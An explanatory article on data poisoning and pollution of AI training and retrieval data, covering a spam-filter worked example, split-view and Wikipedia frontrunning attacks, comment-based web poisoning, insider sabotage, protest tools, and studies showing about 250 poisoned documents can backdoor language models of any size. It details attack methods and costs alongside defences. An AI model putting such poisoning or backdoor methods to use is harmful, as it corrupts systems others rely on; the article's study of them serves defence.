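# Data poisoning and data pollution: how corrupted data enters AI systems, surfaces as errors, and is diagnosed and repaired

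## What data poisoning and data pollution are

Data poisoning is the deliberate alteration of data so that a system that learns from it, or relies on it, behaves wrongly. Data pollution is the contamination of a shared data source with false or degraded material, whether or not anyone intended it. Both matter because a machine-learning model gets its behaviour from examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. To build a spam filter, for example, a developer collects messages that people have already marked as spam or legitimate, then runs a procedure that adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to make its errors on those messages as small as possible. The resulting rule in effect summarises the examples, so anyone who can change the examples can change the rule without touching the program.

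### Where data enters

A large language model, the type of system behind a chatbot, takes in data at several points. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large general dataset, much of it collected from the public web. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the standard catalogue of attacks on such systems, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters might need 11 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of training text. That is too much text for a developer's staff to read. The next stage, fine-tuning, is further training on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as example answers written by people. Developers then often ask people to compare the model's answers, and adjust the model towards the answers they prefer. Some systems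 also keep learning from their ordinary users, for example by treating every click on a "report spam" button as a training example.

Other data reaches the system only once it is running. In retrieval-augmented generation, software finds documents related to a user's question and passes them to the model with the question. A factory control system reads its sensors. A false document or reading in these live data feeds changes the output but not the parameters. Removing the bad item stops the error, unless a model has already trained on it.

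The two routes can combine. Vassilev and colleagues describe systems for detecting cyberattacks on industrial plants. Operators often retrain these systems on data from the running plant because its normal signals shift over time. An attacker who imitates the signals of corrupted sensors during retraining can leave the system unable to detect a later attack.

### How far the two words reach

The NIST taxonomy limits poisoning to attacks on the training stage. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a memorandum from Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, starts from the same definition but elsewhere extends it to "upstream knowledge repositories", the stores from which a finished system retrieves information. The wider sense is more useful to someone who has to keep a system working, because a false document in one of these stores can produce the same wrong answer as one in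 the training set.

"Data pollution" has no standard definition. The term can be a loose synonym for poisoning or refer only to unplanned contamination. The working definition given above requires that the corrupted source be shared. An employee who quietly alters a company's private fine-tuning set is therefore poisoning it, but this isn't pollution because nobody else uses the data. An honest mistake that hundreds of websites copy from one another does count as pollution, even though nobody intended it. A false statement planted in Wikipedia is both poisoning and pollution. Hershkovitz traces such manipulation back to well before language models, to ideological editing campaigns on Wikipedia and link farms built to skew search results. Those campaigns targeted readers and search engines, but the same pages are now also used in training sets.

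### Problems that resemble it

Data drift is a change in a system's input data over time that no attacker caused. For example, customers may start paying in a new way or a sensor may age, and a model that was reliable last year then makes more mistakes. The early symptoms can match those of poisoning, so drift complicates diagnosis as well as definition.

An evasion attack alters a model's input and leaves the model itself unchanged. Researchers have modified stop signs so that image classifiers labelled them as speed-limit signs. Attackers also use cruder methods, such as cropping, masking or blurring images. Vassilev and colleagues recount a study of a commercial phishing-page detector in which 100 of the 4,600 samples the detector had marked as uncertain turned out to be evasion attempts of this kind. Cleaning the training data would not undo these attacks, because nobody had tampered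 with that data.

Prompt injection is possible because a language model receives both its instructions and its data as text, through one channel. An attacker hides a command in a web page or an email, and the model may carry it out as if the user had typed it. Prompt injection overlaps with poisoned retrieval, and the NIST taxonomy classifies the poisoning of a lookup database as indirect prompt injection. A workable way to distinguish them is by how the planted text causes harm. A document with a false drug dosage causes harm when the model uses it as evidence, which calls for better sources. If a document tells the model to forward the user's mail, the harm comes from the model following a command, and the remedy is to limit what the model can do.

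A hallucination is a confident answer that is false or unsupported. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, treat hallucination as mainly a reliability problem, with no active attacker. But they list noisy or biased data among its common causes, so an answer that looks invented may come from polluted data.

### A spam filter, worked through

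Take a filter that scores only the words present in a message and treats spam and legitimate mail as equally likely beforehand. For each word it compares two rates: how often the word occurs in known spam, and how often in known legitimate mail. The first rate divided by the second gives the weight of that word as evidence. Multiplying the weights of all the words in a message gives the odds that it is spam:

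odds of spam = (rate of word 1 in spam ÷ rate of word 1 in legitimate mail) × (the same ratio for word 2) × …

The filter flags the message if the odds exceed 1. (The multiplication assumes that words occur independently of one another. They don't, but filters of this type, called naive Bayesian filters, work tolerably well anyway.)

Suppose the training set holds 100 spam and 100 legitimate messages, and "invoice" occurs in 10 of each. The word's weight is 10/100 divided by 10/100, which is 1, so it is neutral evidence. An attacker then adds 100 messages to the training set, all labelled spam, all containing "invoice", and otherwise similar to the existing spam. The word's rate in spam rises to 110/200, or 0.55, while its rate in legitimate mail stays at 10/100. Its weight is now 5.5, and the filter's estimate of the probability of spam from that word alone rises from 50 to about 85 per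 cent.

| Message | Odds of spam before | Odds of spam after | Result after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate, contains "invoice"; other words favour legitimate 3 to 1 | 0.33 | 1.83 | Flagged, wrongly |
| Legitimate, contains "invoice"; other words favour legitimate 20 to 1 | 0.05 | 0.28 | Delivered, rightly |
| Legitimate, no "invoice"; words favour legitimate 3 to 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | Delivered, rightly |
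| Spam, contains "invoice"; other words favour legitimate 2 to 1 | 0.50 | 2.75 | Flagged, rightly |

The filter now blocks legitimate mail that contains "invoice" if its other words favour legitimacy by less than 5.5 to 1. A long letter from a regular supplier may well get through when a two-line note with a bill attached does not. Mail without the word scores exactly as before, and the filter catches some spam it used to miss. In a test on 200 messages with the original mix, only 10 legitimate messages would contain the word, so accuracy could fall by at most five percentage points. The overall score would give little cause for alarm, even though an accounts department would find the filter close to useless.

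The attacker can do this with correctly labelled messages. Recipients who report junk mail about invoices as spam are right, so a search for mislabelled messages would find nothing. Vassilev and colleagues call an attack clean-label poisoning when the attacker controls the examples but not the labels. They give malware detection as a natural setting, because anyone can submit a file to a shared threat database and antivirus tools then label it.

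Two of the assumptions keep the damage narrow. If the 100 added messages contained only the word "invoice", every other word would appear in a smaller share of spam. A word that had occurred in 40 of 100 spam messages would now occur in 40 of 200, its weight would halve, and ordinary spam would begin to get through, which somebody would notice. If the filter also learned from its training set how common spam is, it would now start every message at 2 to 1 odds of being spam. "Invoice" alone would then bring the odds to 11 to 1, and even mail without the word would be more likely to go to the junk folder.

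### Three aims

The NIST taxonomy groups attacks that poison training data by the attacker's goal. Availability poisoning aims to make the model worse at everything, until people stop using it. Targeted poisoning changes the model's output for a small number of selected inputs but not for others. Backdoor poisoning teaches the model a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a word, a phrase or a pattern in an image.

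The spam filter can illustrate all of them. The invoice attack causes a chosen error, though a rather broad one. Doing the same with thousands of everyday words would cause general degradation, because almost every legitimate message would contain at least one of them. To create a backdoor, an attacker would need to get messages that share a nonsense word and are marked legitimate into the training set. The filter would then let through spam containing that word but work normally for everyone else, since nobody else types it. Gu and colleagues built the first attack of this sort in 2017, on image classifiers. They added a small patch to some training images and changed the labels of those images. The trained classifier then put any image with the patch into the class they had picked.

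How easily a defender can notice an attack depends a good deal on its aim. Vassilev and colleagues say that general degradation usually shows up in standard measures such as accuracy. They call targeted poisoning "notoriously challenging to defend against". A backdoor requires more of the attacker, who has to influence the training data and later place the trigger in an input. But an ordinary test set is unlikely to contain the trigger, so the model can pass every routine check.

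### Early cases

Much of this also began with spam filters. At a conference on spam at MIT in January 2004, John Graham-Cumming, the author of a Bayesian filter called POPFile, presented two attacks on it. The first padded spam with random words, and only 0.04 per cent of the altered messages got through. For the second, according to a BBC account quoted in Slashdot's *Armoring Spam Against Anti-Spam Filters* (2004), he sent himself one message 10,000 times, each time with different random words. He used the copies that got through to train an "evil" filter, which then picked out the best words to add. This attack worked but was impractical because it relied on feedback: the sender had to learn which copies had arrived.

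People came to call this "Bayesian poisoning", but by the definitions above it was evasion, because the learning took place in the attacker's filter and the target filter did not change. A technical report from the same year, by Stern, Mason and Shepherd at Dalhousie University, describes an attack closer to poisoning. They added common English words to spam in both the training set and the test set. Precision, the share of flagged messages that are spam, fell from 84 to 67 per cent in one test and from 94 to 84 per cent in another. The filter was now flagging too much good mail, as in the invoice example.

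Vassilev and colleagues date the first known poisoning attack later, to 2006, against software that generated signatures for detecting computer worms, and they date the poisoning of spam filters to 2008. These dates depend on what counts as a poisoning attack. In *interesting paper*, a post to the mailing list of the SpamBayes spam filter, Mason (2008) shared the abstract of the 2008 work and called it very similar to the Dalhousie report. According to the abstract, whose claim was stronger than the report's, an attacker with access to only 1 per cent of the training messages could make SpamBayes useless, and a more focused attack could keep specific emails from reaching a victim.

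All of these were experiments. The first real-world case in the NIST taxonomy is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Tay learned from its conversations as it had them, so users could feed it abusive material without breaking into any system, and Microsoft took it down within 24 hours. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail to try to retrain Google's spam filter to let other malicious mail through. Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning difficult in practice because it requires some control over training. Systems that keep learning from what strangers send them, as Tay and the Gmail filter did, give those strangers some of that control.

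### From bad data to repair

Suppose the invoice attack hits a company's mail. The junk comes in through the report button, and after the next retraining the filter blocks real invoices. Screening the reported messages might have prevented this, and monitoring the reports might have revealed the sudden run of invoices. Otherwise the first sign is a supplier's complaint, some weeks later, that nobody pays its bills. The operator, who is responsible for the system, then has to decide whether the complaint points to an attack, drift or chance. If the company keeps a verified clean copy of the training data, the operator can compare the current data with it and find the 100 extra messages. A verified clean copy is a dated snapshot whose content somebody has checked and whose hashes (short codes computed from the files) show no change since. The messages' provenance, the record of where they came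 from and what anyone did to them, may show how they got in. The operator can then remove them, retrain the filter and check that bills arrive again. Without a clean copy, the operator has to identify the extra messages from the data alone, and the labels don't help because they are all correct.

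## Finding where training data can be altered

Most of the people who could alter a training set have no access to the developer's computers. To find them, an operator can trace each item back, copy by copy, from the files the training program reads to where it first appeared. At each location, the operator notes who can change the data, how long a change must last to reach the next copy, and who would notice it.

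The training data for the mail filter in the invoice example can be altered in only a few ways. Employees add messages through the report button, and anyone who sends them junk can add messages indirectly. Administrators can edit the stored messages, and whoever maintains the retraining program can change which messages it reads. A language model's training data can be altered in far more ways, most of them outside the company. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance that the US National Security Agency wrote with five partner agencies, asks organisations that use outside data to make sure that the data is sound when it arrives and that nobody can change it afterwards. Ensuring that the data is sound on arrival is harder, because the operator has no control over who edits a web page.

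### Datasets that are lists of addresses

Many image datasets list the web addresses of images instead of including the images themselves. LAION-400M, a public dataset for training image models, lists about 400 million addresses, each with the caption that accompanied the image there. Publishers leave out the images because of storage costs, copyright or privacy. Anyone who wants to train on such a dataset runs a program that downloads each image from its address.

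Suppose a family's website shows a photo of a dog, and a curator adds the photo's address and caption to a dataset in 2021. A year later the family lets the domain registration lapse, and a stranger buys the domain for a few dollars and puts a different picture at the old address. A developer who downloads the dataset in 2023 gets the stranger's picture with the family's caption. This is called split-view poisoning, because the curator and the developer see different content at the same address. The stranger can't change the caption, but the list of addresses and captions is public, so he can look for domains whose captions suit his purpose. He also doesn't have to guess when anyone will download the data, since he controls the domain for as long as he pays for it.

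Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, measured how far ten such datasets were open to this. They counted a domain as expired if lookups from two data centres, in May 2022 and again in August, all failed to find it. They then checked which of these names a registrar offered for sale, and worked out what share of the pictures $1,000 would buy, starting with the domains that gave the most pictures per dollar. Their results for six of the datasets were:

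| Dataset | Released | Pictures on expired domains | Pictures that $1,000 could buy | Downloads per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% | at least 15 |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 3.70% | at least 0.17% | at least 3 |
| Conceptual Captions 3M | 2018 | 1.04% | at least 0.08% | at least 29 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 0.71% | at least 0.05% | at least 10 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 1.51% | at least 0.10% | at least 5 |
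| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 0.29% | at least 0.01% | at least 7 |

A much smaller sum might be enough, since controlling 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M cost no more than $60 a year at July 2023 prices. That share is about 40,000 pictures. In a test on its own copy, the team needed only 1,000 to make a model misclassify a chosen image 60 per cent of the time. Older lists tend to be more exposed because more of their domains have lapsed, but new lists can be exposed too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and $1,000 would already have bought control of 0.1 per cent of it on the day it came out.

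Lapsed domains are a risk only if people still download pictures from the old lists, so Carlini and colleagues bought six from each dataset and logged the requests for a year from August 2022, answering every request for a picture with an error. About 15 million requests arrived each month, many from crawlers unrelated to the datasets. The team counted a download only if a single internet address requested at least 90 per cent of a dataset's pictures on their domains, and if those pictures made up at least half of that address's requests. They recorded more than 800 downloads this way in six months, any of which an attacker with the same domains could have poisoned. The true number is probably higher, since the test misses anyone who splits a download across several machines.

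These prices and counts are now out of date, and some publishers have acted since. By the 2024 revision of the paper, six of the datasets, including LAION-400M and Conceptual Captions 3M, came with a hash for each picture. The team had also added an optional hash check to img2dataset, the program that made about three-quarters of the requests the team logged. The option protects only people who switch it on, and a developer with an older copy of a list may have no hashes to check. Three large datasets from 2023 (MMC4-FF, Falcon RefinedWeb and OBELISC) appeared after the team's first warning and still had no hashes. In May 2025 the NSA named LAION-2B and COYO-700M as vulnerable, but it relied on the 2023 figures. Anyone who uses such a dataset has to check when the publisher issued their copy of the list, whether it has hashes of the pictures themselves, and whether the download program compares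 them.

### Editing Wikipedia just before a snapshot

Developers train on regular snapshots of the whole of Wikipedia, which the site offers because it forbids crawlers from copying the live pages. Volunteers undo most vandalism within minutes, but if a false sentence is in an article when the snapshot program reads it, the sentence stays in that snapshot even after an editor removes it from the site. In frontrunning poisoning, an attacker makes the edit just before the program reads the article.

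When Carlini and colleagues studied the English Wikipedia, its snapshots began on the 1st and 20th of each month. Several programs worked through the articles in parallel, each in numerical order, and took nearly a day. Wikimedia, the foundation that runs Wikipedia, published the starting times, and the programs kept a steady pace from one snapshot to the next. That made the reading time of each article predictable:

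expected reading time ≈ start of this snapshot + (reading time in the last snapshot − start of the last snapshot)

If the program reached an article nine hours into the last snapshot, it would reach that article about nine hours into the next. Most predictions were accurate to within about 30 minutes. Wikipedia doesn't publish the earlier reading times, but the team could infer them from which edits the last snapshot included. Inferring them added a similar amount of error.

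An edit fails if it is made after the program has read the article for the snapshot, or so early that an editor removes it before then. To estimate the risk of removal, the team looked at 18 months of edits and found that about 32 per cent of those that editors reversed had lasted more than an hour. For each article, they then calculated the chance that an edit would still be there when the snapshot was taken, counting it as zero if the edit came too late. With the best choice of timing, this chance averaged 6.5 per cent over all articles.

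This is the source of the claim that an attacker could alter up to 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia. It means that if somebody edited every article once, about one edit in fifteen would end up in the snapshot. Nobody could do that in practice, because Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and bans vandals. The team itself edited nothing. The figure is more useful for estimating the risk from an attacker who targets a single article. If each attempt had a 6.5 per cent chance, independent of the others, then 24 attempts in a year would give about an 80 per cent chance of reaching at least one snapshot. The attacker would still have to avoid a ban, and the developer would have to choose that snapshot.

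Wikipedias in other languages are often more exposed. The share ranged from 0.95 to 25.3 per cent across those the team examined, with a median of 8.2 per cent. A small encyclopedia takes less time to copy, so it is easier to predict when a given article will be copied. Developers of multilingual models also tend to rely on Wikipedia more heavily than developers of English ones.

Carlini and colleagues propose two defences, both of which force an attacker to keep a bad edit in place for longer. The first is to read the articles in random order when making the snapshot. If editors take 2.5 hours on average to find vandalism and the snapshot takes 24 hours to make, this protects about 1 − 2.5/24 of the articles, or nearly 90 per cent. It works less well against someone who restores the edit each time an editor removes it. The second is to hold the snapshot back for a day and apply the corrections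 that trusted editors make in the meantime before releasing it. Editors undo about half of bad edits within five minutes and about 90 per cent within a day, so the delay would cut the vandalism in a snapshot to a fifth. Neither defence helps much with edits that reviewers find plausible or articles that hardly anyone watches.

Researchers at Wikimedia acknowledged the weakness before the paper came out. Two years later, the NSA still described the snapshots as happening at known times, and still recommended that collectors such as Wikipedia use a random order and a review period. An operator can get much of the benefit of a review period without waiting for Wikimedia. Wikipedia's edit history is public, so the operator can take a snapshot a few weeks old and drop any passage that editors have since removed as vandalism.

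### Comments on other people's websites

Wikipedia is a small part of a modern pretraining set, making up 0.067 per cent of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent open dataset, according to *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026). Nearly all the rest come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Some of those pages let strangers add text, so an attacker doesn't need to own the site or know which pages a developer will use.

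Graf and colleagues estimated how often a planted comment would reach a training set. They found comment systems on 3.4 per cent of some 182,000 archived pages. When they replaced existing comments with their own text, 71.9 per cent of it survived the step that turns a web page into plain text. Of the pages that got that far, 5.5 per cent passed Dolma 3's filters for language and quality. The chance that an attempt on a randomly chosen page succeeds is the product of the three:

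0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13 per cent

Though small, that is about twice Wikipedia's share of the dataset. At this rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the final set, which was enough for a backdoor in earlier experiments. A program that posts comments automatically could do that. The estimated rate is probably too high, though, because the team worked with archived pages and its own test sites, so it couldn't see the spam defences that a live site might have. It also used only one filtering pipeline. Adverts, the other route it examined, failed completely because their text doesn't appear in the crawler's plain-text output.

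Website owners can prevent much of the poisoning that comes through comments by requiring people to log in, limiting how fast they can post and moderating what they write. WordPress runs on 85 per cent of the pages with comments, so changing its default settings could protect many of them. AI developers can remove comments before training or treat them as a separate, less trusted source.

### Insiders and paid labellers

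Once the data is in the company's own storage, only staff, contractors and others with account access can alter it. In 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, sued a former intern for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) over damage to its model training. Mo and Goh (2024), reporting for Reuters, cite an internal memo that accuses him of sabotaging training tasks through "code manipulation and unauthorized modifications". According to Wang and Jin, the memo dates the tampering to June and July 2024 and attributes it to his discontent with how the company allocated resources. None of these reporters mentions altered data, though "unauthorized modifications" could include that.

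These are ByteDance's claims, and the company also had reasons to play down the damage. It publicly called rumours of losses in the millions of dollars, involving 8,000 graphics processors, "seriously exaggerated". TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024) adds that, according to the company, the interference affected a research project but not its official projects.

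On the facts alleged, then, this was sabotage of training and not data poisoning. An operator's inventory should still cover it, because a person who can change the training code can make it skip, repeat or relabel examples without altering the stored files. Comparing those files with a clean copy would not reveal the change. The inventory therefore has to include the programs that load, filter and label the data, and everyone with permission to change them. NSA recommends that whoever revises a dataset sign the revision digitally, and that people be able to add to the record of changes but not rewrite it; code needs a similar record.

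Paid labellers decide the labels but can't choose the examples, the reverse of the invoice attacker's position. A labeller who marks invoices as spam could do as much damage as the sender of the junk mail, and one who ranks a chatbot's answers can push it towards a particular product or opinion. Hershkovitz counts labelling by crowds of outside workers among the ways an attacker can get in. An operator can have two people label each item separately and compare their answers, which roughly doubles the cost of labelling and catches a lone saboteur but not a group working together. Mixing in items with known labels is cheaper and also catches careless labellers.

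### Borrowed datasets and models

Few developers collect all their training data themselves. They use a public dataset or fine-tune an existing model, and inherit every weakness in how the data was collected. Carlini and colleagues found that two smaller collections, the Public Multimodal Dataset and LAION-Aesthetics, consist almost entirely of pictures from LAION-2B-en. A developer who uses one of these may not know that it draws on LAION-2B-en, so the inventory has to include the sources each dataset was built from.

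This is harder with a model, because the buyer can't read the training data from its parameters. Further training may not remove a problem either. Graf and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which backdoors from pretraining survived fine-tuning. The NSA advises buyers to ask the supplier which data it used and to get formal certification that none of it contained known compromised material. This certification gives limited assurance because it covers only known problems, so a supplier that never checked its data could sign it honestly.

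Training on another model's outputs raises the same difficulty, though less obviously. Developers often have one model rewrite web text, or write example answers, for the next model to learn from. Rewriting removes some poison. When Graf and colleagues put planted text through a rewriting step, strings meant to make a model produce nonsense lost their effect, as did strings that repeated an instruction. But about two-thirds of the planted claims, such as that one carmaker is better than another, kept their meaning. Reworded claims are also harder to trace, because searching for the original sentence no longer finds them. An operator who trains on such text should keep the originals and record which one each passage came from.

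### Poisoning as protest

Some people corrupt data openly, to defend their work or to discourage AI companies from taking it. Nightshade, a tool released in January 2024, changes a picture in ways that people hardly notice but that distort what a model learns from it. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a study of such tools and the communities that use them, cites a finding that fewer than 100 treated images could corrupt what Stable Diffusion XL, an openly available image generator, produces for a particular prompt. People downloaded Nightshade 250,000 times in its first five days, which is a measure of interest in the tool. Later work found that protections of this kind weaken when developers adapt their training or enlarge the images first. None of this evidence shows that Nightshade has damaged a commercial model.

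Poison Fountain does something similar with text and code. Zhang and colleagues date its release to December 2025. Website owners who support the project configure their sites to recognise AI crawlers and pass their requests to the project's server, which generates a new page each time. The pages look like technical documentation or ordinary program code but contain deliberate errors. Three members of the team checked a sample of 322 pages from August 2026 and found at least one made-up fact, misused function or piece of broken logic in 68 per cent. Hardly any two pages are alike, so a developer who finds one can't find the rest by searching for copies of it.

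To affect a model, such a page has to get into a crawl, pass the filters and then change what the model learns. Zhang and colleagues found 14 Poison Fountain pages in Common Crawl's archives for January to June 2026. All came from the developer's own address, and the one independent site they checked did not appear there. They also ran 2,000 pages through published filtering pipelines. The strictest kept 0.1 per cent of the prose, the second 13 per cent and the most lenient 51 per cent. The prose that failed was rejected because of its format. The rule that removed most of it requires most words to contain a letter, and it removed an even larger share of genuine technical documentation.

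Poison Fountain's code did much better. The filter for StarCoder2, an open model that writes programs, passed 93.6 per cent of it, compared with 95.0 per cent of ordinary code from the code-sharing site GitHub. However, StarCoder2's developers took their code from repositories, not web pages, so Poison Fountain's code would reach them only if somebody uploaded it to a repository. A tool called Slopinator already does this automatically.

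There is no evidence for the last step, because Zhang and colleagues didn't train a model on the material or test any company's private filters. They did find one page of machine-made gibberish in FineWeb, a public pretraining dataset. It came from Nepenthes, an older project that traps crawlers in an endless maze of links. FineWeb's crawls end in June 2025, before Poison Fountain existed. In TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini*, Eric Hal Schwartz argues that commercial models are hard to poison because companies filter and review their data, but he gives no figures. The tests on public filters suggest that his claim needs evidence, at least for code. However, 14 pages is very little material, and their mistakes are unrelated, whereas the documents behind a backdoor all reinforce the same wrong behavior. Poison Fountain may matter more to developers with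 small datasets and few checks. Schwartz makes a similar point about hospitals, banks and government agencies, which are not the protesters' intended targets.

### The inventory in one table

The table brings the entry points together. Where nobody has measured a price, it gives the kind of cost involved.

| Entry point | Access the attacker needs | Cost to the attacker | Who can close it |
|---|---|---|---|
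| Dataset published as a list of addresses | Ownership of a lapsed domain | At most $60 a year for 0.01% of LAION-400M, at 2023 prices | The publisher, by issuing hashes; the developer, by checking them |
| Wikipedia snapshot | Permission to edit, and good timing | No fee; the risk of a ban | Wikimedia, by random order or delayed release; the developer, by using older snapshots and later corrections |
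| Comments on web pages | An open comment form | About 190,000 attempts for 250 documents, by one estimate | Website owners; the developer, by removing comments |
| Pages served only to crawlers | A website | Hosting; Poison Fountain supplies the content | The developer, by checking sources and content |
| Reports and ratings from users | An ordinary account, or just the address of someone who has one | Time | The operator, by reviewing reports before retraining |
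| Labelling | A job as a labeller | Time, for which the operator pays | The operator, by labelling twice and adding test items |
| Stored data and training code | Staff permissions | Dismissal and legal action if caught | The operator, by limiting permissions and signing changes |
| Borrowed dataset or model | Influence over any of its sources, or permission to publish it | Varies with the source | The supplier; the operator, by tracing sources and refusing what it cannot trace |
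| Text written by another model | Influence over what that model read | Unknown | The operator, by keeping originals and records |

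## Judging how much corrupted data does harm

An attacker who gets 250 comments into a training set of 150 million documents can cause some kinds of harm more easily than others. The comments won't make the model noticeably worse overall, and they may do little to a fact that the rest of the data states correctly thousands of times. But they can be enough to plant a simple backdoor, because whether a backdoor works depends mainly on the number of poisoned documents in the training data and hardly at all on the amount of clean text.

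### The same 250 documents in larger and larger models

Earlier experiments on pretraining usually assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1 per cent. That made large models look safer because they train on more text, so an attacker would have to supply more poison. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption by training 72 models from scratch.

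The team trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for getting the best model from a given amount of computing. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice that amount, so the training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each set at random positions and ran every combination three times.

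Each poisoned document began as ordinary text and turned into gibberish after a trigger phrase. A model that learned the backdoor would write normally until it met the trigger and then produce gibberish itself. This is a mild form of harm, but the team could measure it without any fine-tuning. They used perplexity, which shows how improbable a text is, given the probability p that a model assigns to each token:

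perplexity = exp(−average of ln p over all tokens)

If every token had a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity would be 20. Random text has a higher perplexity than fluent text. Each model continued 300 test passages, once with the trigger and once without, and the team compared the average perplexities. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because the text was visibly degraded by that point.

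With 100 documents the attack failed. With 250 or 500 it worked at every size, and the increase at the end of training was above 200. Without the trigger, the models wrote normally. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens, a quantity that shrinks quickly beside the rest of the data:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | One poisoned token in every |
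|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 29,000 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 95,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 333,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 619,000 |

The share fell to less than a twentieth of its earlier value, but the attack worked just as well. An assessor who had tested only the smallest model and assumed that the attack's success depended on the percentage would have expected the largest model to need about 5,400 documents.

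The timing of the backdoor's appearance supports the same conclusion. Anthropic, the AI company that ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, published charts of the models' progress. With 500 poisoned documents in the data, the backdoor appeared between about a quarter and just over half of the way through training. With 250, it appeared later, at 45 to 75 per cent. Across both cases, the models had been trained on about 110 to 275 poisoned documents by the time it appeared.

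### Why clean data doesn't dilute a backdoor

The spam filter from the first section makes this less surprising. In the invoice attack, 100 added messages raised the weight of "invoice" from 1 to 5.5 because the filter had only 100 other spam messages to learn from. If it had 10,000 spam and 10,000 legitimate messages, with "invoice" in a tenth of each, the same 100 additions would raise the word's rate in spam from 0.1 to 1,100/10,100, or 0.109. The word's weight would then be 1.09, and the attack would fail.

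Now suppose the attacker plants 20 messages that contain a nonsense word and are labelled "legitimate". Filters often add one to each count so that a word that has never appeared in spam doesn't get a rate of zero. With 100 original messages of each kind, the word's rate is 21/120 in legitimate mail and 1/100 in spam, a ratio of 17.5 to 1 in favour of legitimate. With 10,000 of each, the rates are 21/10,020 and 1/10,000, a ratio of about 21 to 1. Having a hundred times as much clean mail doesn't weaken the backdoor, because none of that mail contains the word.

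Something similar probably happens in a language model, though it does much more than count words. Training adjusts the parameters a little after each batch of text. If a phrase never occurs in ordinary text, that text does little to correct what the model has learned about the phrase.

Model size is another possible explanation. In the main experiment the models grew along with their training data, and larger models tend to learn more from each example, which might have offset the dilution. The runs on half and twice the usual data help test this because they changed the amount of clean text fourfold at a fixed model size. The backdoor still appeared after about the same number of poisoned documents.

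Souly and colleagues also varied the share of poisoned examples, from 0.1 to 5 per cent. They resumed training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Whatever the share, models that had seen the same number of poisoned examples switched about equally often. The attack needed more poisoned examples when many of them fell into the same batch. The team suspects that a model needs a certain number of separate adjustments to learn the switch, and putting more poisoned examples in each batch gives it fewer.

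Fine-tuning gave much the same result. The team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger, and fitted a curve to the results:

success rate ≈ 0.86 × n^(−0.86^b)

Here n is the total number of training examples and b is the number of poisoned ones. On this curve, an 80 per cent success rate takes about 30 poisoned examples in a training set of 1,000 and about 34 in a set of 100,000, so the poisoned share falls from about 3 per cent to 0.034 per cent. Other equations would fit nearly as well, so the exact numbers are not very reliable.

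When the team repeated the language-switching test on GPT-3.5 Turbo, through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, it took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples for the attack's success rate to pass 80 per cent, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The threshold did depend on the learning rate, which sets how large each adjustment to the model is. At the highest rate 20 examples were enough, while the lowest required 90. A threshold measured with one set of training settings may therefore not apply to another.

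Clean data can even help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), researchers used poisoned fine-tuning examples to teach models an unwanted persona. Qwen3-8B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, showed the persona in 39 to 61 per cent of tests on average when the poison made up 2 to 15 per cent of the data, but in less than 5 per cent when it made up 60 per cent or more. Diluting the poison had this effect only when the clean examples were of the same kind as the poisoned ones. With general instruction data, the model almost never picked up the persona, so an operator can't assume that all clean data is equally protective or equally harmless.

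An earlier result with images fits the pattern but does not prove it. Carlini and colleagues achieved their 60 per cent success rate with 1,000 pictures, only 0.00025 per cent of LAION-400M. The same number made a safety filter mark a chosen harmless image as indecent more than 90 per cent of the time. Previous attacks on such models had often needed 40 times that share. But the team reported only one quantity of poison in one dataset, so their result shows that a tiny share can do harm, but not how the required number would change in a larger dataset.

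### What further clean training does

Developers keep training a model after pretraining, which can weaken a backdoor. When Souly and colleagues continued training the poisoned Pythia models on only clean text, the switch to German gradually became less reliable, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. In the Llama tests, where all the poison came at the start of fine-tuning, training on 100,000 clean examples reduced the attack's success rate to nearly zero.

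Clean training also had a drawback, because it made the backdoor in one Pythia model harder for a defender to set off by accident. Just after poisoning, the model sometimes reacted to phrases that merely resembled the trigger. Further training on clean text soon stopped this, but the real trigger still worked much of the time.

The team also imitated safety training by teaching the models to answer German questions in English. Between 50 and 100 examples greatly weakened the backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 100 or more cut its success rate to below 30 per cent. In Pythia, 2,000 examples almost eliminated it. These results are encouraging, but the examples trained the models against exactly the behaviour the backdoor produced. A developer who doesn't know what a backdoor does can't choose matching examples and has to hope that general training covers it.

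### Harmful behaviour takes more poison

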